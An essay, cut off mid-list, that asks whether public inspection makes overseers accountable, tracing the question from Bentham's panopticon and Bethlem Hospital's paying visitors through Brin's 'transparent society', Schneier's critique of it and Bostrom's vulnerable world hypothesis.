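# Does letting the public watch the watchers make surveillance accountable? Open inspection from Bentham's prison to the oversight of AI

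## The argument that open doors prevent tyranny

People whose job is to watch others have power over them. A prison keeper, a police force with cameras or a company that stores its users' conversations can use that power well or use it to bully, blackmail or pry. Any society that relies on such overseers needs a way to check them. One way is delegated inspection, in which a court, a regulator or an appointed inspector examines the overseer on the public's behalf. Another is open inspection, in which any member of the public may come and look.

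In 1787, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) made an early and influential case for open inspection while describing a prison in which one person could watch hundreds of others. He argued that the prison would be safe from abuse because anyone could walk in and watch the people in charge. Present-day proposals to publish police search records or to open up the safety files of AI companies rely on much the same reasoning.

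### The prison and its guards

Bentham described the building in letters from White Russia, where he was staying with his brother Samuel, an officer in the Russian service. In *Panopticon, or, the Inspection-House* (1791), he credits Samuel with the design. A ring of cells surrounds a central lodge, and partitions keep the prisoners apart. Each cell has a window in the outer wall and an iron grating on the inner side, so daylight passes through and an inspector in the lodge can see the prisoner against the light. The prisoner cannot see the inspector, because blinds cover the lodge windows and thin screens inside the lodge block stray light that would reveal his presence. At night, lamps with reflectors replace the daylight. A tin tube runs from each cell to the lodge so that the inspector can hear even a whisper.

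Bentham wrote that the inspector would ideally watch every prisoner at every instant. Since nobody can do that, he designed the prison so that each prisoner would always have reason to think someone was watching, and no way of finding out otherwise. He thought the plan would work equally well for hospitals, schools, factories and madhouses.

In Letter VI, Bentham lists among the plan's advantages an answer to the Roman satirist Juvenal's question, "Who will guard the guards?" In an ordinary prison, he observed, a prisoner mistreated by an under-keeper can hardly ever complain to the head keeper. A conscientious head keeper in a crowded gaol can give prisoners few chances to do so, and many head keepers give them none. From the central lodge, the head keeper would know when and how each subordinate did his duty or neglected it. He could also punish lapses more severely, since the building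 made the duty so much easier. Bentham called this answer satisfactory. It protects prisoners from the junior staff but leaves nobody supervising the head keeper.

Visitors fill that gap. Some of them are magistrates, who inspect prisons as part of their office and, in Bentham's account, hate doing it. In a prison of nine hundred cells, they must open the doors one at a time, come close to each inmate and risk catching a fatal fever. While they look into one cell, the staff can tidy up the worst of the rest and threaten or coach the people inside. In Bentham's building, a magistrate would walk into the lodge and see everything at once. If Newgate, the main London prison, had followed this plan, a magistrate could have inspected all of it in a quarter of an hour with its keeper.

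The rest are ordinary people, such as prisoners' relatives and sightseers. Bentham describes them as the superintendent's deputies while he is faithful to his trust, and as "witnesses and judges" if he is not. He considers their reasons for coming "perfectly immaterial", provided that they come. He therefore wants the doors open to "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world", and suspects that anyone who objects has something to hide.

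### Six steps from an open door to a well-behaved keeper

Bentham never broke the argument down, but his conclusion depends on a chain of six claims:

1. Anyone may enter the prison.
2. Visitors see what the keeper does.
3. They recognise abuse when they see it.
4. They report it.
5. Someone with power over the keeper acts on the report.
6. The keeper, expecting all this, behaves well.

Opening a prison to visitors does little to prevent tyranny unless they can both see what happens inside and tell someone about it. Otherwise, the keeper has no reason to fear them.

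Bentham put nearly all his effort into showing that visitors would be able to see. He compared a magistrate who trudges from cell to cell with one who sees the whole prison from the lodge. This is a good argument, because a surprise visit is worth much more when the staff have no time to prepare for it. But the comparison shows only that visitors could see the *prisoners* quickly. They could judge the keeper's conduct only indirectly, through its effects on the people in the cells. A starved or bruised man in a well-lit cell would be evidence against his keeper, but a visitor could not learn from the lodge what the keeper spent on food, which punishments he ordered the night before, or whether he took bribes.

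The drawings raise a further doubt, because in the revised design of 1791 galleries and rows of seats filled much of the centre, and no single room had a view of all the cells. Duff complains in *Contra Bentham* that the prisoners would have had better views of other cells than the staff did.

Bentham took for granted that the public would be free to enter. He allowed for regulations to prevent disturbance, and for "very special reasons" that might justify closing a public establishment, but didn't explain who would write the regulations or judge the reasons. If the keeper does, he controls whether the public can inspect him. Duff also found, in the Bentham manuscripts at University College London, a plan to charge visitors for admission. A fee keeps out the poor, who would have included many of the prisoners' families. It also gives the keeper a commercial interest in what visitors see.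 This could help or hurt accountability, because he would want visitors to keep coming but might learn to put on a good show.

In Letter VI, Bentham does not consider whether visitors would recognise abuse. His claim that visitors' motives do not matter makes this omission more serious. A magistrate knows the rules and can tell lawful punishment from unlawful, and a mother knows how her son looked a month ago. A sightseer knows neither the rules nor the prisoner, and may mistake cruelty for ordinary prison discipline, or enjoy it.

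Bentham's only support for the idea that visitors would report what they see is the word "witnesses". Letter VI provides no complaints office where they could give evidence, and no protection for a relative who fears that the keeper will take revenge on the prisoner. The word "judges" is even more of an overstatement, because visitors can only disapprove and cannot impose a sentence. Bentham names the head keeper as the person who will punish junior staff. He names nobody who would dismiss or fine the head keeper on a visitor's word, although the magistrates presumably had some influence.

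Bentham expects the thought of an audience to restrain the keeper much as it restrains the prisoners. But a prisoner cannot tell whether anyone is in the lodge, whereas the keeper knows when he has visitors and cannot predict only when the next ones will arrive. That uncertainty may be enough to deter slow and lasting abuses such as hunger and filth, which he cannot put right in the time it takes someone to cross the yard, but it is a much weaker safeguard against a beating after the doors have closed to visitors.

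### The public opinion tribunal

No British government built the prison. *Bentham's Prison* (Semple, 1993) traces Jeremy Bentham's twenty years of dealings with politicians, using manuscripts that earlier scholars had not examined. Samuel did build a "school of arts" on the same principle in Russia in 1807, according to Steadman's *Samuel Bentham's Panopticon*. Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* reports that Jeremy had long hoped the government would reform itself through reason and good sense, and that its rejection of the panopticon helped convince him that it existed to serve its own members. From then on he wanted institutions that would hold officials in check whether or not they meant well.

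These later plans centre on what Bentham called the Public Opinion Tribunal. He described it in an unfinished essay of 1822 and again in his *Constitutional Code*, and admitted it was a fiction, though a useful one. It has no building, no fixed membership and no rules of procedure. Anyone in the world who takes an interest in how officials behave belongs to it, whether man or woman, citizen or foreigner. Its members do their work by listening to debates and trials, holding meetings, writing for newspapers, or putting on political plays. It is recognisably the same idea as the "great open committee" of 1787, applied to the whole state rather than a prison.

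Bentham acknowledged the tribunal's limits. As Tyler explains, its only immediate power is publicity. Bentham therefore added safeguards that Letter VI lacks, and many of them support the steps he had earlier left to chance. Officials would have a legal duty to produce the information the public needed to judge them, so scrutiny would no longer depend on what a visitor happened to see. Government could neither ban nor tax political discussion. Citizens could enter grievances in an official complaint book, and ministers would have to inspect their departments every year and follow up on the complaints.

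Bentham also gave the electors power to act. In the *Code* they can remove ministers, judges and other officials, and can order the trial of an official they have removed for misconduct. The electors are a much smaller group than the tribunal, however, because they include only men over 21 who can read. A woman, a foreigner or an illiterate labourer could help to expose a corrupt official but would have to hope that voters took notice. *The institutionalisation of public opinion* describes a further channel, through juries and judges. With public opinion built into the courts, Bentham was willing to let judges decide the constitutional limits of power.

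Bentham's designs for an institution called the Sotimion address a risk similar to retaliation against witnesses, using one-way visibility to protect the observer from punishment. Collins (2022) examines these designs in *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth* and applies the idea to Bentham's theory of public opinion. Collins concludes that Bentham also valued secrecy as protection for people who criticise government abuses.

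Bentham remained extremely optimistic, writing in the *Code*, "Tyranny would be banished from the earth, could it but once be sufficiently known". The surrounding provisions suggest a more cautious view, that tyranny would end only if public knowledge of it were combined with complaint books, free newspapers, elections and trials.

### Foucault's objection

The panopticon is known outside Bentham scholarship mainly because of the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984). *Panopticism*, a chapter of his *Discipline and Punish* (Foucault, 1977), treats the building as a model of how modern institutions control people. An inmate who may be watched at any moment ends up policing himself. The chapter also sets out Bentham's case for open doors in full, which readers sometimes forget. Bentham argues that an inspector who arrives without warning can judge at a glance how the place is working,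 and that any member of society has the right to come and see. The new power therefore cannot "degenerate into tyranny", because society as a whole supervises those who exercise it.

Translation accidentally blurred the passage and dropped the word "open". Semple (1992), in *Foucault and Bentham*, notes that Foucault put Bentham's phrase into French as "grand comité du tribunal du monde", and that his English translator then turned this back into a "great tribunal committee", which makes no sense.

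Foucault does not find the open doors reassuring because, as he writes five pages before describing them, it does not matter who is in the tower. The director's family, friends, visitors or servants can take his place, and their motive may be curiosity, malice or a taste for watching punishment. The more such observers there are, the more likely the inmate is to be caught out, and the more anxious he is about being watched.

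Bentham said that visitors' motives did not matter, and he counted this in favour of his plan because even an idle visitor restrains the keeper. Foucault considers the same visitors from the prisoner's point of view. Because blinds hide whoever is watching, the prisoner cannot tell a citizen checking on the keeper from a guard checking on the prisoners. Since the citizen can judge the keeper only by looking at the prisoners, each extra check on the keeper also puts the prisoners under more surveillance. More visitors might therefore make the keeper fairer while making the prisoners' lives harder to bear.

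In *The Eye of Power*, a conversation with Jean-Pierre Barou and the historian Michelle Perrot that *The Montréal Review* republished in 2023, Foucault also criticised the faith that eighteenth-century reformers placed in public opinion. He argued that they expected opinion to be just by nature and to spread of its own accord, and overlooked that it travels through newspapers and publishers controlled by economic and political interests. Those interests can therefore affect whether visitors recognise abuse and whether their reports reach anyone. Visitors whose newspapers have taught them to despise convicts, for example, may think a cruel prison is just.

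He went further and called the panopticon a machine "in which everyone is caught", including the watchers. Perrot asked whether the prisoners would gain anything by taking over the tower. He agreed that they would, provided that this was not their final purpose, but asked whether a panopticon with prisoners in the tower would be much better, since the watching itself would not change.

### Semple's reply

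Quinn, in *Post-modern moments in the application of empirical principles*, regards Janet Semple's 1992 article, subtitled "A Defence of Panopticism", as the best example of how Bentham scholars have answered Foucault. By his account, she grants that Foucault's analysis is powerful, finds some common ground between him and Bentham, and accuses Foucault of carelessness about history. Her most serious complaint is that Foucault writes as though the power inside the prison were wicked, even though he holds that truth and justice are products of power and knowledge. She sees no clear grounds for this moral judgment, since "the existence of evil surely presupposes good".

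The complaint has some force when applied to the open doors. Somebody has to decide whether a prisoner is better off with a brutal keeper and no visitors or with a decent keeper and many visitors. Bentham could approach that choice because he judged every arrangement by the pleasure and pain it produced. Foucault shows that the visitors do harm, but he offers no way to weigh that harm against the beatings they might prevent.

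This reply addresses Foucault's philosophy but not his observation about the visitors. Someone can think that being watched by many strangers is hard on a prisoner without being a sceptic about justice. A follower of Bentham should count that distress along with everything else, but Bentham does not count it in Letter VI.

Scholars still disagree about how harsh Bentham's prison would have been. Tyler quotes the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, who thought the regime inside "not particularly harsh". Duff, who defends Foucault's reading, points to shaven heads, fourteen-hour working days and a profit for Bentham himself, and objects that the whole design works by deception. The long hours and the profit also matter to the argument about tyranny, because a keeper who lives off his prisoners' labour has a motive to overwork them, and anyone watching overworked prisoners from the lodge would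 see what looked like a well-run prison.

### Visibility and accountability

Both sides in this dispute tend to speak as if being visible and being answerable were the same. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a definition of accountability that separates the two. He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

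Visibility alone provides none of these, though it may provide information for an account. The keeper in Letter VI is at least partly visible, but he owes his visitors no explanation, they have no right to question him, and he faces no consequences if they leave disgusted. Bovens allows for informal consequences, including a ruined reputation, so a newspaper scandal can complete the accountability relationship. This helps Bentham's argument where overseers care what the public thinks of them, but does little for it where they are anonymous or the public approves of what they do.

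An overseer can also be accountable without being watched by the public. In his writings on evidence, Bentham wanted courts open as a rule, but Tyler lists nine kinds of case in which Bentham would allow a judge to restrict publicity, including those that touch "the peace and honour of families". The judge still had to keep a record of what witnesses said in private, so that others could review the decision later and the judge's power did not become arbitrary.

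The example depends on the difference between seeing the overseer and seeing the people he oversees. Someone who reads a keeper's accounts and register of punishments is looking mainly at the keeper, while someone who looks into the cells from the lodge is looking mainly at the prisoners. In Bentham's building, the way to inspect the keeper is to inspect everybody else. Bentham seems to have been somewhat uneasy about this, because his plan had the prisoners wear masks when warders brought them out for Sunday worship, with members of the public sitting in the middle of the building.

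### Five questions for every case

Nobody built Bentham's prison in England, so his plan to open it to the public was never tested there. Other institutions have tried something similar, beginning with Bethlem Hospital, a London asylum that let in paying visitors. The American writer David Brin has since proposed extending the principle so that everyone can watch everyone. Five questions, drawn from the weak points in Bentham's argument, can be used to compare these institutions and Brin's proposal.

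1. **Who may look?** Bentham's answer was everybody, subject to regulations and an entrance fee. In practice the answer may be a court, a journalist with a lawyer, or a handful of approved experts.
2. **What do they see?** They may see the overseer's own conduct, or chiefly the lives of the people under observation.
3. **Who controls the record?** A keeper who can shut the door or coach the inmates decides what visitors find. So does an agency that can edit or delete its own files.
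4. **Who can act?** Someone must be able to demand an explanation and impose a penalty, and must be willing to do so.
5. **Who gains knowledge by looking?** Foucault called the panopticon a laboratory, in which power over people keeps yielding new knowledge about them. Inspection can do the same. A visitor to Bentham's prison would have gone home knowing who was inside and in what condition, and an official inspector with access to every cell and every register would have known a good deal more.

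## Bethlem Hospital and its paying visitors

Bethlem Hospital, the London asylum nicknamed "Bedlam", was open to the public long before Bentham recommended public inspection. Until 1770, almost anyone could walk through its wards and look at the patients. In 1814, a party of reformers found patients there naked and in chains, including a man whom the staff had kept fastened to an iron bar for more than a decade. Some historians argue that conditions at Bethlem got worse because the public had stopped coming.

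The hospital began as a religious house in 1247 and was holding insane patients by 1403. From the sixteenth century a board of governors ran it together with Bridewell, a house of correction. In 1676 Bethlem moved to a palatial new building at Moorfields, where the cells opened off long galleries.

### Who came and what they paid

Nobody knows when public visiting started. The governors' minutes first mention it in 1637, as an existing practice. In *The Lost Hospitals of London*, the hospital's archivist, Gale (2012), says he thinks it dates from the sixteenth century or earlier. He suggests that people of the time would have expected a hospital to be open to the public unless there was a reason to close it. Other hospitals also let the public in, according to the Bethlem Museum of the Mind's *Visiting Bethlem*.

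Many visitors were sightseers. Jonathan Swift's party in 1710 saw the lions at the Tower, then Bedlam, and finished the day at a puppet show. In 1749 William Hutton, a young man who had walked from Nottingham to buy bookbinding tools, chose Bedlam because he could spare only a penny. Others came to bring food to relatives, to leave money for the poor, or to inspect the hospital for the City's aldermen.

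Entry was officially free, but the porter expected at least a penny, and the Prince of Wales gave five guineas in 1735. Between the 1720s and 1770, the collection boxes brought in £300 to £350 in an average year. The much-repeated figure of 96,000 visitors a year comes from dividing the £400 collected in an exceptional year by a penny per visitor. If the average gift was a shilling, £400 would mean 8,000 visitors, and Gale considers a total in the thousands more believable. Foucault repeated the higher figure in his *History of Madness* and applied it to 1815. Free visiting had ended 45 years earlier, so his dating wrongly places the crowds at the time of the worst-known abuses.

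The governors wanted money and, above all, rich patrons. Jamieson's *Dark Tourists at Bedlam* describes large alms-boxes in the shape of a man and a woman, boards naming benefactors, and a table showing what the patients ate. In the 1740s visitors could buy a threepenny poem that praised the food and the clean beds. Educated visitors also said the patients offered a moral lesson by showing what happened to people who let their passions overthrow their reason.

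None of the orders Gale quotes gives supervising the staff as a purpose of visiting. The governors supervised the staff themselves. Six of them met every week to examine the steward's accounts, view the provisions and see the patients due to enter or leave, according to a description of London reproduced in The Grub Street Project's *New Bethlehem Hospital*. Bethlem therefore had both open and delegated inspection, and relied on delegated inspection to manage the house.

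### From open wards to signed tickets

The governors tightened the rules for more than a century before they abandoned free access. Gale quotes most of the orders below from the governors' minutes.

| Year | What the governors ordered |
|---|---|
| 1637 | Staff may not beg from visitors or keep their gifts |
| 1657 | No visiting on Sundays |
| 1677 | Ordinary visitors leave at the evening bell, but "persons of quality" and governors' guests may enter after it |
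| 1681 | Men may enter the women's wards only in daylight and with a female member of staff |
| 1699 | Staff turn away disorderly people and idle apprentices |
| 1764 | Constables and assistants guard the galleries against holiday riots |
| 1766 | The doors stay locked for three days after Easter, Whitsun and Christmas |
| 1770 | Visitors need a ticket signed by a governor, unless they come with one |

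In their order of 1770, the governors complained that "improper Persons" disturbed the patients, who were "often Robbed of their Provisions and Cloaths". Protecting patients may not have been the only motive. Jamieson, in *The Unhappy Mansion*, connects the change with a new fashion for tender feeling, which made laughing at the insane look coarse. British Online Archives' *The historic records held at Bethlem Museum of the Mind* links the change to the governors' growing use of rents from donated land. They could not have made it if they had still depended on the boxes, whose takings fell to £20 or £30 a year.

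Bethlem had admitted nearly everyone until 1770. After that, people with tickets could still visit, but the governors chose who could come and so selected their own inspectors.

### What the sightseers noticed

Visitors harmed the patients. In 1753 an anonymous gentleman wrote to a London paper, *The World*, that he had found "a hundred people at least" running about the wards unsupervised. The visitors insulted patients until the patients flew into a rage, and then laughed. The poet William Cowper, who had gone as a boy, remembered pitying the patients but finding some of them funny, and being angry with himself for it.

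The letter of 1753 is the closest in Gale's collection to the kind of public-spirited report that Bentham's argument depends on. Its writer recognised cruelty by other visitors, published what he saw, and called on the governors to provide attendants. But his only criticism of the hospital was that it failed to control the visitors. The governors posted constables eleven years later, although nothing connects their order with his letter.

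Sightseers could easily see how the hospital treated its patients. César de Saussure, a traveller who toured the building in 1725, found most of the patients on the upper floor in chains and "terrible to behold". He described them as one of the sights of London. Even the flattering poem that visitors took home as a souvenir described the rooms of the wildest patients as "torn and litter'd, like Hog Sty". Bentham thought that the motives of curious visitors did not matter, but their assumptions about madness mattered a good deal at Bethlem, because a visitor who believed that chains and straw were the normal way to keep a lunatic would have seen nothing to report.

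Visitors also saw a prepared version of the hospital. Jamieson argues that the staff developed routines for entertaining them and had time to get ready, because they knew when the public would arrive. The public learned mostly about the patients. Newspapers and books described the patients' delusions and life stories, while the keepers' conduct attracted much less interest.

### What the investigators found

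Edward Wakefield, a Quaker land agent who hoped to found a better asylum in London, set out to inspect Bethlem in 1814. The hospital was asking Parliament for money to rebuild, and it turned down his first requests. He then found a governor, Alderman Cox, to take him inside on 25 April. Wakefield later told the Committee on Madhouses that Cox became too distressed to stay and left before they had finished the men's side. The steward refused to let the party continue without Cox.

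Wakefield returned on 2 May with Robert Calvert, another governor; Charles Western, a Member of Parliament; and four other gentlemen. In one room they found about ten women, each chained to the wall by an arm or a leg and wearing only an unfastened blanket-gown. A similar room on the men's side had "the complete appearance of a dog-kennel". Many other patients lay naked on straw in their cells. Wakefield's party questioned the keepers, talked to the patients, and felt the feet of a man who complained of the cold.

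In a cell on the lower gallery they met William Norris, whom later writers usually call James. He had an iron ring riveted round his neck, and a twelve-inch chain joined it to an upright bar. Iron also pinned his arms to his sides, and another chain held his right leg to the bed. He could lie on his back or stand against the wall. Norris read the newspaper every day and discussed the war sensibly with his visitors. The keepers confirmed the account, including Wakefield's statement that Norris had spent more than twelve years in this condition.

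Margolis (2016), in *How I feel about Bedlam*, notes Norris's part in violent incidents, though that hardly explains why he had to wear irons day and night for years. The reformers made him the face of their campaign. *William Norris restrained by chains at the neck and ankles*, a widely circulated etching by the artist Arnald, gives 2 May as the date of the sketch, although some histories say that Wakefield brought the artist on a later visit, on 7 June.

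The parliamentary inquiry itself ran from 1815 to 1816. A select committee of the House of Commons under George Rose began hearing witnesses in May 1815, and more evidence followed in the House of Commons' *The first annual report on madhouses*. Scandal at the York Asylum, which a local magistrate had exposed in 1813, had also helped to bring it about. The committee could question the people who ran Bethlem, and it learned things that no visitor could have seen from a gallery:

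- John Haslam, the apothecary, said that a keeper had been dismissed some years earlier after a woman patient became pregnant twice. When another woman accused a different keeper, he denied it, and Haslam told the committee, "I do not know whether we got at the truth".
- Thomas Monro, the physician, thought irons "fit only for pauper lunatics", as quoted in the Bethlem Museum of the Mind's *200 Years Ago Today 8*. He didn't use them on his forty or so private patients, who had about as many servants.
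- Elizabeth Forbes, the new matron, said that women had been spending four days a week in bed. Her evidence appears in the Bethlem Museum of the Mind's *200 Years Ago Today 14*.
- Richard Stavely had applied several times for the release of a relative, James Tilly Matthews. He said that the hospital would not explain why it was keeping him, as the Bethlem Museum of the Mind's *200 Years Ago Today 1* records.

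Casual visitors and investigators both saw chains, straw and dirt. The investigators also asked how long a patient had been in chains, who had ordered it, and whether it was necessary. With the answers, they could use what they saw as evidence against particular people. Monro and Haslam both lost their posts, and Haslam published his own version of events in 1818, in *A letter to the governors of Bethlem Hospital*. Parliament passed no new law on madhouses for another thirteen years.

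### Did closing the doors make Bethlem worse?

Patricia Allderidge, Gale's predecessor as archivist, and Jonathan Andrews are the historians usually cited for the view that visiting had protected patients. On this account, the public did patients a great deal of harm but also kept an eye on the staff, and the worst abuses came after 1770, when fewer outsiders were looking. In *Bedlam revisited*, a thesis on the hospital from 1634 to 1770, Andrews argues that Bethlem was more exposed to outside pressure than any other hospital of its time. He also finds that its squalor and brutality were less extreme than its reputation suggests.

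Visitors could plausibly have helped even if they never complained, because the governors needed their money and so had to keep the building fit for visits. In 1598, the governors inspected Bethlem for the first time in over forty years and called it too filthy for anyone to enter. Some historians think they were worried about putting off visitors. Repairs followed, and the governors began to visit more often. After 1770, the financial pressure to attract visitors had almost gone.

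The dates fit this explanation less well than they first appear to. Norris entered Bethlem in 1800, and the staff put him in irons within a few years, some thirty years after the ticket rule. Much else had changed by then. The hospital's treasurer had gone bankrupt in the 1780s, and wartime prices had raised its costs. In 1791 its surveyor asked for £8,660 for repairs, but the governors granted only a fraction of that. By the time Wakefield arrived, parts of the building were uninhabitable.

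Staffing may have mattered more than any of this. Wakefield counted about 75 men in the care of two keepers and an assistant, or 25 patients to each attendant. At Dr Fox's private asylum near Bristol he found 28 servants for 70 patients, and nobody in chains. Some of those servants presumably cooked and cleaned, so the true gap was smaller, but Monro also pointed to staffing when explaining his private practice. Forbes's experience also suggests that staff mattered. Within a week of arriving as matron in 1815, she decided to have every woman up, washed and dressed each morning, and she did so without any help from the public as soon as she could get the clothes.

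Unequal records also weaken the comparison. A committee of Parliament later questioned Bethlem's staff about pregnancies, punishments and how long each patient had been in chains, but none did so in the 1750s. An inquiry then might have found another case like Norris's. Saussure's account shows that patients were in chains while the public was still walking past them, so at least some of what shocked Wakefield was old practice.

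Abuse did not depend on whether an asylum had once been open to sightseers, either. Another witness, Henry Alexander, had found two women chained to the stone floor of a workhouse at Liskeard in Cornwall. At Tavistock in Devon, the workhouse master tried to keep him out of three cells. Staff had moved the inmates and washed the cells that morning, but the smell nearly suffocated him. He had come without warning, which supports Bentham's belief in surprise visits. But he was also looking for neglect, and he persisted after being refused.

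Outsiders who came to Bethlem on the hospital's terms achieved little. According to the Bethlem Museum of the Mind, a witness named Simmonds said that staff had handcuffed Matthews as a punishment for speaking against Haslam, and that they used to take visitors to see Matthews and his writings. After the hospital moved to its new building in 1815, distinguished guests toured it with its officers and signed a visitors' book. In the extracts in Get History's *Sketches in Bedlam*, a Russian grand duke expresses his "utmost satisfaction" and a marquess complains about smelly sinks. In 1818 a former patient, Urbane Metcalf, published a pamphlet about the cruelties that he said went on there every day, reproduced in Get History's *The Interior of Bethlem Hospital*. Metcalf had a grievance, but as a patient he could also see what happened on the wards when no guests were there.

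Closing the doors may therefore have caused the abuse, but this is unproven. The ticket rule much more clearly helped to hide abuse, because it let the hospital refuse Wakefield at first and then cut his inspection short. If Bethlem had still been open, he could have walked in with the crowd and found Norris sooner. The other visitors might have been outraged to see a man in an iron harness, or they might have treated him as entertainment.

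## A society in which everyone can watch everyone

David Brin, a science fiction writer with a doctorate in physics, proposed extending public inspection beyond institutions such as Bentham's prison and the Bethlem asylum to almost everything. In *The Transparent Society*, Brin (1998) argued that surveillance technology would spread regardless of the law, and that the danger was that too few people would be able to use it. He therefore wanted citizens to be able to watch the police, officials and companies that watch them, which he called "reciprocal transparency".

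### Two cities full of cameras

In the book's first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, Brin describes two near-future cities with cameras in every public place. In City Number One, only the police can see the pictures, while in City Number Two anyone can, and there are also cameras inside the police stations. As Sauve notes in a review, *The Transparent Society, David Brin*, the cities differ only in who controls the cameras.

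A resident of City Number Two can use a camera to look into the room where officers watch the screens. This is more direct than inspection in Bentham's prison, where visitors had to judge the keeper by looking at his prisoners. But the resident can also follow a neighbour down the street on camera, so Foucault's worry about prisoners exposed to any curious stranger would apply to everyone who goes outdoors.

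Brin (2016) later saw Singapore's Smart Nation programme as an example of City Number One. Private companies had put sensors in some elderly people's publicly managed homes to alert relatives if the residents stopped moving and to record when they used the toilet. Singapore's law allowed the authorities to use Smart Nation data for policing without asking a court or consulting citizens. The government assured residents that the system was benign, but Brin objected that they could not verify or enforce this promise.

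Brin believes that people have only ever held the powerful to account by insisting on seeing what they do, never by stopping them from seeing. His book also describes conditions in which openness fails and secrecy may be the only hope for the "little guy", and he keeps a place for encryption and anonymity. He compares mutual openness to nuclear deterrence in the Cold War, which seemed risky but worked. Deterrence, however, depends on each side being able to hurt the other.

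### Why equal disclosure can favour the strong

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) attacked the proposal on this point in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, arguing that mutual disclosure keeps the balance between equals but fails between people with different amounts of power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases for your name, open a file on you or put you on a watch list. Seeing the officer's card gives you no comparable power. Likewise, a patient whose doctor asks them to undress gains nothing by asking the doctor to undress first.

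Schneier suggested treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. He gave no numbers, but suppose, purely as an illustration, that a citizen has a power of 1, an officer has a power of 3, and each starts with 2 units of information about the other. The information is worth 2¹ = 2 to the citizen and 2³ = 8 to the officer. The table shows what happens if one or both then disclose one more unit about themselves.

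| Who discloses one more unit | Worth to the citizen | Worth to the officer | Officer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2¹ = 2 | 2³ = 8 | 6 |
| Both | 3¹ = 3 | 3³ = 27 | 24 |
| Only the citizen | 2¹ = 2 | 3³ = 27 | 25 |
| Only the officer | 3¹ = 3 | 2³ = 8 | 5 |

When the officer and the citizen both disclose, they learn the same amount, but the officer's lead grows from 6 to 24. On these numbers, mutual disclosure is much worse for the citizen than privacy and slightly better than one-way surveillance, which gives the officer a lead of 25. Brin thinks the old kind of privacy is no longer available, so for him the relevant comparison is between mutual disclosure and one-way surveillance. Schneier would rather have only the officer disclose, which cuts the lead to 5.

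He therefore supports openness about government, including cameras on police officers and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and laws that open official records and meetings. His main example is Erik Crespo, whom New York police arrested in 2005, at the age of 17, over a shooting in an elevator. A security camera had filmed the shooting, and Crespo's guilt was not in doubt. But he said that a detective had tried to talk him out of getting a lawyer, and the detective denied under oath having questioned Crespo at all. Crespo had secretly recorded the conversation on an MP3 player. After his lawyers produced the recording, prosecutors offered him seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective was indicted for perjury.

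The exponent model cannot explain this result because it treats every piece of information as equally useful. Crespo could have done little with the recording on his own, but this one recording overcame a large difference in power because it showed misconduct and there was a court to hear it.

### Brin's reply

Brin accepted that powerful people may gain more from information than weaker people do. But he argued in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that the powerful can exploit this advantage best when they act in secret, and that weaker people can gain more from information by combining. Unions, campaigning organisations and, more recently, loose online groups let citizens pool their influence. Modern societies also set elites against one another, for instance regulators against business magnates.

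If an organisation raises the citizen's power in the illustration from 1 to 2, the citizen's information is worth 9 and the officer's 27 when both sides disclose. The officer's lead falls from 24 to 18, which is still three times the lead before either side disclosed anything. Pooling closes the gap only if it makes citizens about as powerful as the police.

Brin also argues that openness protects privacy, and gives the example of a restaurant. Diners rarely eavesdrop on the next table because the people there would catch them, and everyone considers snooping worse than whatever the snoop might overhear. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, people could listen through them unseen. The comparison fits well for people who can see one another and care what the others think. But someone watching a street camera from home is more like the listener behind the screen, unless City Number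 Two also shows people who has been watching them.

His evidence that citizens can already stand up to the police is weak. He writes that officers arrest people almost monthly for recording them, and that judges throw out the arrests "every time", but he gives no figures. Even if he is right, the people who made the recordings were still arrested.

Brin and Schneier both want citizens to be able to film the police, but they disagree about whether citizens can avoid being watched themselves. Brin asks who would decide which people count as a dangerous elite. He argues that elites would control the definition and exploit every exception. Schneier partly answers this by tying openness to the use of official power. In his view, a detective should be on camera in the interview room but not at home. This doesn't settle what to do about powerful companies, which hardly appear in his 2008 examples.

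Brin also challenges his critics to name one case in which elites let others stop them from watching. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, think that societies can still refuse mass surveillance by banning facial recognition, limiting how long anyone may keep data, and breaking up alliances between governments and technology companies. Brin has some support from New Orleans, where police were still using live face recognition in April 2026 despite a city law, according to the ACLU's *News & Commentary about Surveillance Technologies*. But this is only one police force, and there might be far more surveillance without bans.

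Brin's pessimism about the law also undermines his own plan. Few police forces would volunteer to broadcast from their control rooms, so City Number Two needs a law that compels them and someone to enforce it. If the powerful can evade any law that limits what they see, they can presumably evade this one too. Brin could reply that citizens have often won this kind of openness in the past, but they have also won some privacy laws.

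### Could everyone together stop a catastrophe?

In an essay also called *The Transparent Society*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, mako yass takes Brin's idea further. If everyone could see everyone else, yass argues, people could stop someone from using a technology that threatens the whole species, with less risk of tyranny than if only the state did the watching.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, describes the threat by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is an atomic bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.

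Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, and no global body can reliably solve problems between states. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

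The threat of punishment would not stop everyone from using an easy bomb. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter, which in a world of eight billion means over 8,000 people. The state would have to catch each of them while they were still preparing. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" that could do this:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted pictures and sound to a central system.
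2. AI software analyses this material as it arrives and picks out suspicious activity.
3. A "freedom officer" reviews what the software has found and can question the wearer, or send a drone or the police.
4. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for signs of abuse.

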